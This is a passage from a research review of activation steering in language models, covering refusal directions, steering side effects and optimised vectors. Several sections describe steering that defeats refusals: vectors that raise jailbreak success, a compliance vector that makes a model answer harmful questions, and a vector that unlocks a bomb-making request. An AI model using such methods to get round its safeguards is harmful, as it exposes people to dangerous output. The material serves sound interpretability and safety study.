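A cone qualifies only if mixtures of its basis directions control refusal as well as the basis directions do. The team tested 256 random mixtures from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the cones gained dimensions, the weakest mixtures became noticeably worse at controlling refusal, especially in smaller models.

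Directions at right angles may still depend on each other. When the team removed one direction, a second one at right angles to it also weakened in later layers, because those layers compute new activations from the altered ones. The team therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one tended to have a smaller effect. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they don't all work through the same mechanism.

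This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms the model normally uses, since gradient descent can find vectors that work for accidental reasons. The team did show that changing the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions, so inputs can at least affect it. But they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced by steering with the mean difference. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

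Hawasly, Boughorbel and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether models refuse in the same way regardless of the reason. They computed mean differences for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using at least 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones per category. The categories included crime and hate speech, as well as requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human.

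Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and needless refusals of harmless requests were almost at right angles, at −0.06. The similarities also depended heavily on the source of the prompts. The table compares the four categories unrelated to safety, all from the CoCoNot dataset, with two safety directions, one from CoCoNot and one from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

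| Reason for refusing | Similarity to safety direction, WildGuardMix | Similarity to safety direction, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 0.69 |

All four look much closer to safety refusals when the prompts come from the same dataset, so some of the apparent variety in refusal probably comes from differences in how people wrote the prompts.

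The directions had similar effects when added. Hawasly and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and 88 per cent of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. Refusal rates near 100 per cent leave little room for the directions to differ, though, and the four in the table took effect more gradually at lower strengths.

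Removing the directions separated them better. In Gemma, removing any of the seven other directions cut refusals of harmful prompts from 50 per cent to between 0 and 15, but removing any one of the four in the table left them at 34 to 45. In Llama, refusals stayed between 35 and 64 per cent whichever direction was removed, so none of the directions seems necessary for refusal in that model. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal. However, they took their vectors from a fixed token position and a preset middle layer, without the selection step that Arditi and colleagues used, so a better-chosen vector might have reduced refusals more.

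They also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active more often on refused prompts. At each of three layers of Gemma, they listed the top 1,000 features for each of 11 categories. Depending on the layer, between 421 and 591 features appeared in all 11 lists, out of roughly 1,400 to 1,600 that appeared in any. This much overlap would explain why different directions have such similar effects.

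In a more tightly controlled comparison, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal have a large part in common. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set shared a topic and format. Each set had one question the model couldn't know the answer to, one unsafe request, and an acceptable version of each. Across six models, the two directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy. The parts specific to each kind emerged mainly in later layers.

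These studies narrow the 2024 finding. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can switch refusal of harmful requests on and off in many models, and that result still holds. Their title is broader, and the evidence is now against reading it as a full description of refusal. Several directions have the same effect, and the one a researcher finds depends on the prompts.

The refusal direction can also vary by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the English direction was nearly parallel to the Belarusian one but nearly at right angles to the Bashkir one. The Bashkir signal peaked several layers later, so a researcher who looked only at the best layer for English would have missed it. The simple structure of refusal may come from training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces it, in one model with a billion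 parameters, to training examples whose refusals all open in much the same way.

### What other steering vectors do to refusal

If refusal depends heavily on a few directions, a vector meant for something else may disturb it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested for this effect in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and coordinating with other AIs, and applied them with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They recorded how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, both plain and inside two simple jailbreak templates (prompts designed to get round refusals).

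The success rate of the jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points with some vectors and fell by as much as 50 with others. On average over all behaviours and coefficients, steering changed the rate by 1.5 to 4.2 points on plain requests, depending on the model, and by 1.4 to 20.6 points on requests with a template.

Some of the effects are intuitive, since a more sycophantic model might be expected to comply more. Counterintuitively, steering towards coordinating with other AIs reduced unsafe answers. The cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effects much better than the vector's name did. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed partly along it. In the largest model, a similarity lower by 0.1 was associated with an extra rise in jailbreak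 success of about 19 percentage points per unit of steering coefficient.

The team tested whether the overlap caused the effect by removing the refusal component from each steering vector before adding the vector. The table shows how much of the variation between vectors the similarity explained, for the template with the clearest effect. It also shows how much the average change in unsafe answers shrank after the removal.

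| Model | Variation explained by similarity | Reduction in side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88% | 19% |

The overlap predicts the side effect very well in five of the six models, but removing it leaves at least three-quarters of the effect in place. The team suggests that the vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may rebuild the component after its removal. The first explanation fits well with the work on cones. Similarity to a single refusal direction is therefore a useful warning, but low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a vector for a compliant persona strongly reduced refusals in two models despite similarities of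 only −0.18 and −0.28.

Ordinary users can also notice the side effect. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while a vector for self-awareness, which points the other way, reduced them. The multiple-choice knowledge test that Panickssery and colleagues used to check for side effects would not have caught either change, because it contains no requests that a model should refuse and its format gives the model no chance to refuse.

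## Tests of reliability, from 2024

Most steering results are averages over many test questions, and an average can hide failures. A vector that raises the score by 3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half still raises the average by 1. Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked at each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (NeurIPS 2024) and found that such drops were common.

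### Forty behaviours, one question at a time

The team tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of questions with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the sets came from the Anthropic collection that Panickssery and colleagues had used, covering personality traits, political and moral views, and attitudes to matters such as shutdown and power. The team computed each vector from 40 per cent of the questions in a set, used 10 per cent to choose settings, and tested the vector on the remaining half.

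To measure how strongly a model favoured an answer, they compared the scores it gave to the two options before turning them into probabilities:

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

Tan and colleagues calculated m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is their measure of steerability. If m rises steadily from −3 to 3 over that range, the steerability is 2. If the slope for a question is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and they call the question anti-steerable.

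Every behaviour had some anti-steerable questions, and in several sets they made up almost half. The slopes gathered around one value where steering worked well, as with accepting a neutral change of goals, but often fell into two clusters where it worked poorly, sometimes with one below zero. A badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures, because a second search on the worst sets nearly always picked the same layer as before.

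Even a vector with no systematic effect would push about half of the questions the wrong way, which could explain a share near one half. The measure also counts a slope just below zero the same as a steeply negative one. For the worst sets, the simplest explanation is that the vector doesn't control the behaviour at all. The two clusters are harder to explain by chance, and the team traced some of them to the answer format.

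The letter standing for the intended answer was randomised, which should have kept the vectors from favouring "A" or "B", but many still worked better with one letter than with the other. Steering towards accepting a neutral change of goals was stronger when the intended answer was "B", while steering towards self-awareness was stronger when it was "A". When the options were "Yes" and "No", the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". In some question sets, these differences explained much of the variation between questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

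Correcting for a model's general preference for "A" doesn't remove this bias, since that changes where m starts and not how far it moves.

### Changed prompts

Users will also apply vectors under instructions that the vectors' makers never tried. To imitate this, the team added instructions for or against the behaviour to the questions. For a vector meant to make the model believe that nobody is watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans." The team applied vectors computed from the plain questions to the altered ones, and vectors computed under one instruction to questions with the opposite instruction.

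If steering worked well for a behaviour in the original setting, it usually worked well in the changed one too. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the behaviours rank in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On average, steering had a weaker effect after the change, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. The relationship was weak, with correlations between the gap in behaviour and transfer success of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues point out that this pattern is awkward, because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

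Behaviours that were more steerable in one model were generally more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the team concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Each dataset combines a behaviour with a particular way of asking about it, and this experiment can't separate their effects. All the tests were multiple choice, and multiple-choice results don't always carry over to free text.

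### The case against the usual evaluations

In November 2024, some of the same researchers wrote a broader critique of the field with others. They argued that each steering method had succeeded mainly on tasks and measures its inventors had chosen, often in multiple-choice form, so nobody could tell whether a new method improved on an old one. One group compared several behaviours on a common scale with proper baselines and found that contrastive activation addition had less effect than earlier papers had reported. Another group found that steering could worsen a model's answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation used in its original training would.

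The critics asked for shared benchmarks, tests on free text and long dialogues, and routine reports of damage to a model's other abilities. They also recommended trying methods more flexible than a constant shift. They still thought steering might well be effective for particular purposes, such as refusal. Vectors that worked in one setting tended to work in others, so a small trial could show whether a vector was worth using.

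Their criticism of narrow testing has held up well. In 2025, Da Silva and colleagues retested function vectors, a different kind of vector, and found the same uneven results. However, the figure for lost training computation is a worst case and doesn't represent the usual loss from a carefully tuned vector.

### Seven ways to write the examples

If poor training examples cause the reversals, better ones should reduce them. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets of the same kind. They varied three parts of the training prompts: an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using one, two or all three gives seven types of prompt. For each prompt type and dataset, they computed a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on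 500 questions with a coefficient of 1.

All seven types moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the type, the answers to between 29 and 43 per cent of the questions moved in the opposite direction. This share varied much more between datasets, with 3 per cent in one and 50 per cent in another.

Vectors for the same behaviour, computed from the same questions but with different types of prompt, were often quite different. The cosine similarity between two such vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

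Braun later expanded the study into a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which also compares results on individual questions. Datasets that steered well with one type of prompt generally steered well with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. The correlations for individual questions were much lower, and some were negative. The choice of prompt therefore considerably affects which questions move the wrong way but has little effect on how many do.

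Every test question used the plain format with an answer letter, which might bias the comparison in favour of vectors computed from prompts in that format.

### Predicting reliability from the training examples

The thesis also asks whether the training activations can reveal in advance that a vector will be unreliable. The first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair. Datasets can produce exactly the same vector with very different agreement:

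| Differences between the pairs | Mean difference | Average cosine with the mean | Average length ÷ length of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| (3, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.12 | 2.3 |

In the second row, each difference has length √10 and a dot product of 1 with the mean, so its cosine with the mean is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The mean captures only a small part of what separates either pair. In the third row, the second difference points partly opposite to the mean, with a cosine of −0.71. If a new question resembles that pair, adding (1, 0) may push the model away from the intended answer. The finished vector is (1, 0) in all three cases, so someone who saw only that vector couldn't tell them apart.

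Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have a larger average effect, fewer reversals and a better overall steerability ranking, and all three rank correlations were statistically significant. Steering moved between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of the questions the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets, and about half in the six least steerable. In the last column of the table, individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, where more had cancelled out in the average.

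The second predictor is d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues later used to rank layers. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, about 2 per cent of the negative activations lie on the positive side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and about 31 per cent when d′ is 1. In the thesis, a higher d′ also had statistically significant correlations with larger effects and fewer reversals.

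Even for poorly steerable behaviours, a trained classifier could find some other direction that separated the two groups with little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because a flat boundary can nearly always split 1,000 activations in a 4,096-dimensional space into any two groups.

Braun cautions that the correlations don't prove that agreement causes reliable steering, and the experiment on prompts gives a reason to doubt it. Adding instructions made the differences agree much more closely, and with some of these prompts ten pairs produced almost the same vector as 500, yet steering became no more reliable. This is probably because every pair contains the same instruction, which adds a common part to every difference whether or not that part matters for the behaviour. Agreement can therefore help to rank behaviours that use one prompt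 format, but if it rises after someone rewrites the prompts, the vector hasn't necessarily improved.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor, based on the logit lens. This technique takes the step that turns the last layer's activations into token scores and applies it at earlier layers. Billa measures how often the correct next token scores highest at each layer, and uses the highest rate across layers as the predictor. Computing it requires no training.

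Billa tested the predictor on 24 pairs of categories, with matching templates and about 22 items per category, in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the predictor and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. For continents, the correct token ranked first for 70 per cent of prompts at the best layer, and steering raised the target token's probability by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the correct token ranked first for less than 5 per cent of prompts, and steering typically raised the target token's probability by less than 1 percentage point.

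These correlations are strong but apply to a narrow setting. Across five less carefully matched tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. The predictor is also close to zero on most prompts that the model answers wrongly, so it partly measures whether the model knows the answer. Finally, each prompt has a single correct token as its answer, and no such token exists for a trait such as sycophancy.

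### Larger and newer models

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether steering becomes more reliable as models grow, as it might if larger models represent behaviours more cleanly. The paper applied contrastive activation addition to refusal in the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The method became less effective as the models grew. At every size, subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it.

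Billa found some improvement with size among much smaller models. In the Pythia family, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in the larger models, but it levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The average rise in the target token's probability grew from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. These are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether steering had the wrong effect on fewer prompts.

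Tan and colleagues also measured steerability in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. The rankings of behaviours were highly correlated across all four models, so a behaviour that is hard to steer in a small model is probably hard to steer in a large one too.

Large models may also resist steering more often than small ones. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoder features to push models off the topic of a question. In 3.8 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families did this less often. Switching off 26 features linked to this behaviour reduced the rate of repeated attempts at an answer by 25 per cent.

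These recoveries, at 3.8 per cent, are too rare to explain most steering failures. They could still matter to someone who relies on a vector for safety, because the model may resist a useful intervention as readily as a harmful one.

Newer models also lose coherence at high coefficients. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. Steering every token by the same amount made the text less coherent as the coefficient rose, while methods that adjusted the amount for each token shifted the activations in a more controlled way.

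*Steering at the Source* (2026) tested six personas in two models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and found that coherence fell sooner and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. A range of coefficients that is safe for suppressing a trait may therefore be too wide for amplifying it.

These results give no reason to expect steering to become more reliable as models get larger. However, they come from tests of different behaviours with different methods, and the effect on refusal in one older model family may not apply to other behaviours.

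### Long answers

An intervention has many more chances to go wrong in a long answer, because each steered token becomes part of the context for the next. *VERS* (2026) tested this with a vector that reduces signs of doubt in a reasoning model's answers, which also shortens them. The method adds the vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. The test used 120 mathematics questions and allowed up to 6,144 tokens for each.

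The effect did not fade between the start and the end of an answer. Repetition, a common sign of a model breaking down, fell as the steered answers went on but stayed level when the researchers added a random vector instead.

The team then checked how far each intervention spread, using 789 answers to harder questions, which totalled 1.93 million tokens. Steering strongly changed the probabilities of tokens directly after a steered break, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. It barely changed the probabilities of the other tokens, which it could affect only through the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

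This result is encouraging for occasional steering, but it doesn't show that most methods, which steer at every generated token, would be equally stable. The first test also contained little of the difficult reasoning that needs long answers, because 111 of its 120 questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

### When an average is enough

Steering can be useful even when a vector does not work on every input. A researcher who wants to know whether a direction affects a model's honesty can compare averages over thousands of questions. A company that wants slightly warmer replies can accept that some come out a little colder. A reliable average effect is useful in both cases, provided that the vector does no serious harm on inputs where it has the opposite effect. An operator who uses a vector to prevent dangerous answers needs it to work much more consistently, because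 an attacker can keep trying until one request gets through.

The other reply is that users can test behaviours beforehand and drop the ones that steer poorly, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Directional agreement and d′ take almost no extra computation, and vectors that work under one prompt usually work under another. Screening may not require the large model. Billa found that the logit-lens predictor from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked concepts by their steerability in an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a correlation of 0.85, almost as well as the Llama's own figures did.

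Screening may rule out the behaviour the user needs, as it would for 14 of the 23 concepts in the largest Pythia model Billa tested. It also accepts or rejects whole behaviours, so it cannot remove individual questions that steering moves the wrong way. Even in the six most steerable datasets in the thesis, these made up at least 9.5 per cent of the questions. Identifying those questions in advance is harder, and Hundia and colleagues' attempt gave inconsistent results in free text.

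## Vectors found by optimisation, from 2024

Most methods that followed activation addition compute a vector from activations and only afterwards test its effect on the output. If the vector is the mean difference between two groups of activations, it may mostly reflect differences that later layers don't use. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the positive examples exceed the negative ones by (3, 1) on average, and later layers use only the second number. Rescaled to length 1, the mean difference changes the second number by 0.32, while the vector (0, 1) changes it by 1. Gradient descent would find (0, 1) because it adjusts the vector according to its effect on the output.

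Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, gave a practical reason to doubt the vectors from contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA works best if the text a model writes after an answer letter agrees with that letter. Panickssery and colleagues had found that it typically did, but Cao and colleagues found that the two often disagreed, especially when the answer was unethical. In one training question, the user has found buried gold and can keep it secretly (A) or report it (B). When the team appended "A", added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B continue, the model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth.

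### Raising the probability of an answer

The simplest remedy is the supervised steering vector. The researcher collects prompts x with responses y that show the desired property, then searches for the vector w that makes those responses most probable when added to every activation at one layer:

w* = argmax Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h + w)

The sum runs over every token of every response. Subramani and colleagues had used much the same objective for single sentences, but this method optimises one vector for all the examples.

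Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, in *AXBENCH*, and the results were poor. They used supervised training to find vectors for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. A zero on any of these makes the overall score zero. The supervised vectors averaged 0.026, against 0.239 for mean-difference vectors.

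The training procedure was probably at fault. It always added the vector at its learned length, whereas the test multiplied it by a range of coefficients. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew the coefficient at random during training, so the vector had to work at many strengths. They also tuned the training settings more thoroughly. With the same likelihood objective, their vectors scored between 0.57 and 0.79, depending on the site.

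### Training on preferences

Cao and colleagues used pairs of complete responses to the same question q, one showing the target behaviour (r⁺) and one showing its opposite (r⁻). They measured how far a vector shifts the model's preference towards the first:

G(v) = log [p(r⁺ | q; h + v) / p(r⁺ | q)] − log [p(r⁻ | q; h + v) / p(r⁻ | q)]

loss = −log σ(dβ G(dv)), where d is 1 or −1 at random

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant. Training adds the vector and rewards a shift towards the target when d is 1, and does the opposite when d is −1. The team called this bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). It adapts a common way of fine-tuning chat models on human preferences, but changes only one vector.

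With no vector, G is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and adding v raises the log probability of r⁺ by 5 and lowers that of r⁻ by 5, then βG is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

On Llama 2 7B, adding the vector for compliance made the model answer 73 per cent of harmful questions. It answered none without steering or with either of two mean-difference vectors, one of them from CAA. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals with a mean difference by choosing other examples and selecting the vector by its effects, so the result is stronger evidence about those two vectors than about mean differences in general. Subtracting the BiPO vector cut the success rate of nonsense strings designed to defeat safeguards from 16 per cent to zero. Those strings had been tuned against the unsteered model, so an attacker who tuned new ones against the steered model might do better.

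The vectors raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 for CAA. Steering had little effect on knowledge, as measured by MMLU. With four persona vectors at coefficients of 1 and −1, accuracy stayed between 45.4 and 46.0 per cent, compared with 45.9 per cent without steering. The vectors also worked on two models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2, including a Chinese-language one, although the vectors were trained on English data.

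### One direction for reading and steering

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) learns a change that depends on the activation it is changing. In its strongest variant, LoReFT, the formula is:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R extracts a few numbers from the activation, W and b compute replacements for them, and Rᵀ converts the difference into a change to the activation. Training adjusts all three to make the desired responses more probable. If R extracts only one number, the familiar interventions are special cases. Setting W equal to R adds a constant vector, and setting W and b to zero gives directional ablation. The drawback of the extra freedom is that the result is no longer one direction that a researcher can inspect or scale.

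Wu, Arora and colleagues cut the idea down to a single direction w of length 1 in a method they called ReFT-r1. It learns to detect a concept and to steer towards it at the same time:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w)

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + āw, where ā is the average of the k largest aᵢ

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h′) + λ Σ aᵢ, with the last sum over the other tokens

Each aᵢ measures how strongly token i expresses the concept. If the values are 0, 6, 0, 4 and 1, and k is 2, then ā is 5, so the method adds 5w to every token and penalises the remaining nonzero value, 1. The steering effect can be large only if w already aligns with some of the text's activations, and the penalty discourages w from aligning with all of them. After training, the user adds w with a fixed coefficient.

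ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543 for steering, more than twice the mean difference's score. For detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ReFT-r1 scored 0.938 and the mean difference 0.942. Probes scored 0.940 for detection but only 0.098 for steering, so ReFT-r1's advantage in steering came from including the output in its training.

### How much the objective matters

Wu, Yu and colleagues thought BiPO unsuitable for drastic changes because it compares the steered model with the unsteered one. Suppose a response about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge has a log probability of −200, against −100 for a plain response. A vector that halves this gap has a G of 50. With β at 0.1, the loss is below 0.01 and training nearly stops, although the plain response is still far more likely.

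Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses directly. With y⁺ for the response that contains the concept and y⁻ for the plain one, it computes:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x; h + αw) − (1/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x; h + αw)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Dividing by the lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻| avoids penalising responses for being longer. The weight β⁺ is the gap between the two log probabilities in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1, so unlikely responses get more weight. For Δ⁻, the responses swap places and the method removes any positive component along w instead of adding w. Training therefore favours a direction where adding it produces the concept and removing it suppresses the concept.

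The table gives steering scores for single vectors on the same concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Likelihood, original training | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Likelihood, random coefficients and new tuning | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
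| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

RePS averaged 0.72, three times the score of the mean difference. Most of that gain doesn't depend on preferences, since the retrained likelihood vectors already averaged 0.65. The two objectives were closer on the newer Gemma 3 27B, where likelihood scored 1.228 and RePS 1.269. Those scores come from a revised test with longer answers, so they can't be compared with the table. On Gemma 2, likelihood vectors were slightly better at suppressing concepts, although half of the RePS objective trains for suppression.

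The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mean difference. Its positive and negative examples were responses to different instructions, and GPT-4o mini wrote the positive ones while the Gemma models wrote the negative ones. The vector therefore included differences in topic and authorship that contrast pairs would have reduced. RePS used two responses to each instruction. A mean difference computed from the same pairs might have done better, though it would have to improve a great deal to match RePS.

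BiPO did worse than the mean difference at three of the four sites, after clearly beating it in Cao and colleagues' own tests. Those tests mostly involved shifting attitudes that a chat model can express in any answer, while the concepts here often have nothing to do with the question. Each team's method did better on the tasks that team had chosen, the pattern critics of the field had complained about in 2024.

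Examples are cheap to produce, since each concept needs only 72 pairs and GPT-4o mini can write a response for less than a hundredth of a cent. Tuning takes more work. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran 72 training configurations on Gemma 2, and 168 on Gemma 3, for each combination of objective and intervention. More flexible interventions were not worth the effort on the largest model, where RePS scored 1.269 with a single vector and 0.436 with LoReFT. The coefficient still had to be chosen separately after training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) proposes learning it together with the vector.

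### Training on one example

A researcher can also run the supervised objective on a single prompt and response:

w* = argmax log p(y | x; h + w)

Dunefsky and Cohan showed in 2025 that a vector optimised on one example can change safety-relevant behaviour, according to *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), which extends the approach to models that process images. The result is surprising because one example can't determine the thousands of numbers in a vector. Many vectors would make the same response more likely, but only some would have the intended effect on other prompts.

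Work on Google's Gemini models showed that results can depend heavily on the model. Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained BiPO vectors to improve Gemini 1.5's answers to TruthfulQA. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one training step on one question raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on questions outside the training set, while accuracy on three other benchmarks changed by 1 point or less. After Google updated the model, training on one question no longer gave a statistically significant gain.

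Training on 256 questions still worked on the updated Flash model, raising accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent. But when the model had to answer the same kind of question in its own words, steering made its answers slightly worse. The vector may just have learned patterns in the wording of TruthfulQA's right and wrong options, which the team came to regard as a weakness of the dataset. A mean difference can pick up such patterns too, but optimisation directly favours whatever lowers the loss. The team ended the project when ordinary prompting with examples outperformed the vectors.

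In the same work, removing bidirectional training from the objective made almost no difference, and the team recommended the simpler version.

### Searching without a target

Early in 2024, a researcher whom Turner was mentoring tried optimising a vector without specifying any desired output. The method adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations z at a later layer as much as possible, while holding its length at R. In its basic form, with one prompt, it solves:

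maximise Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

The sum runs over the prompt's tokens. Each new vector must be at right angles to the earlier ones, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same direction. The researcher then generates text with each vector and reads it to see what behaviour appears. If R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the output is gibberish. For most prompts, some length in between gave fluent and varied text. Random vectors of that length mostly just reworded the model's usual answer.

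One experiment trained 32 vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but two made the model answer as if the user were playing Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft, and two others largely stopped it from refusing. Subtracting either of the last two vectors made the model refuse some harmless requests.

The Minecraft vector also worked on other questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish, which tames cats in the game. It got the same question about wolves wrong, although the unsteered model could answer it correctly, so the vector had also disturbed some of the model's knowledge.

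In another experiment, the prompt encouraged a small Qwen model to answer arithmetic problems immediately. Seven of 32 vectors made it work through the steps instead, and one of these raised accuracy on new problems from 11 to 63 per cent. The method also uncovered hidden behaviours that the researcher had planted in two models, such as claiming to love cheese when certain numbers appeared, even though the training prompt did not contain the trigger.

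In the two experiments that reported counts, the researcher read the outputs and judged between an eighth and a fifth of the vectors interesting, after some manual tuning. That rate is useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model might do and can read 32 answers, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular behaviour. A later reviewer liked the idea but had rarely seen anyone use it.

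Commenters raised a common doubt about optimised vectors, that they may work without reflecting how the network normally operates. One pointed out that optimising an input can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact. The reply was that this search doesn't target any particular output, so any coherent behaviour it produces probably came from the model. The planted behaviours support this reply, since they were certainly in the model.

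This defence doesn't apply to supervised vectors, because their training does aim at particular text. In the tests by Wu, Arora and colleagues, the supervised vectors that steered so badly scored 0.912 at detecting their concepts. That score doesn't establish that they match something the model represents, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* also gives reason to doubt that an optimised direction is special. It started from one vector found by unsupervised search and produced hundreds of others at right angles with similar effects. These results weaken any explanation of the model based on the vector, though they matter little to someone who only wants different output.

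### Vectors from a description

All the supervised methods above need a new training run for each behaviour. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the vectors instead:

w = H(s, h)

HyperSteer trains a network to produce a steering vector from the steered model's activations and a description of the desired behaviour in ordinary language. Because the network is trained on thousands of descriptions, a user can type a new one and get a vector without further training. Sun and colleagues report that HyperSteer outperformed earlier activation methods, even on descriptions absent from its training, and roughly matched prompting.

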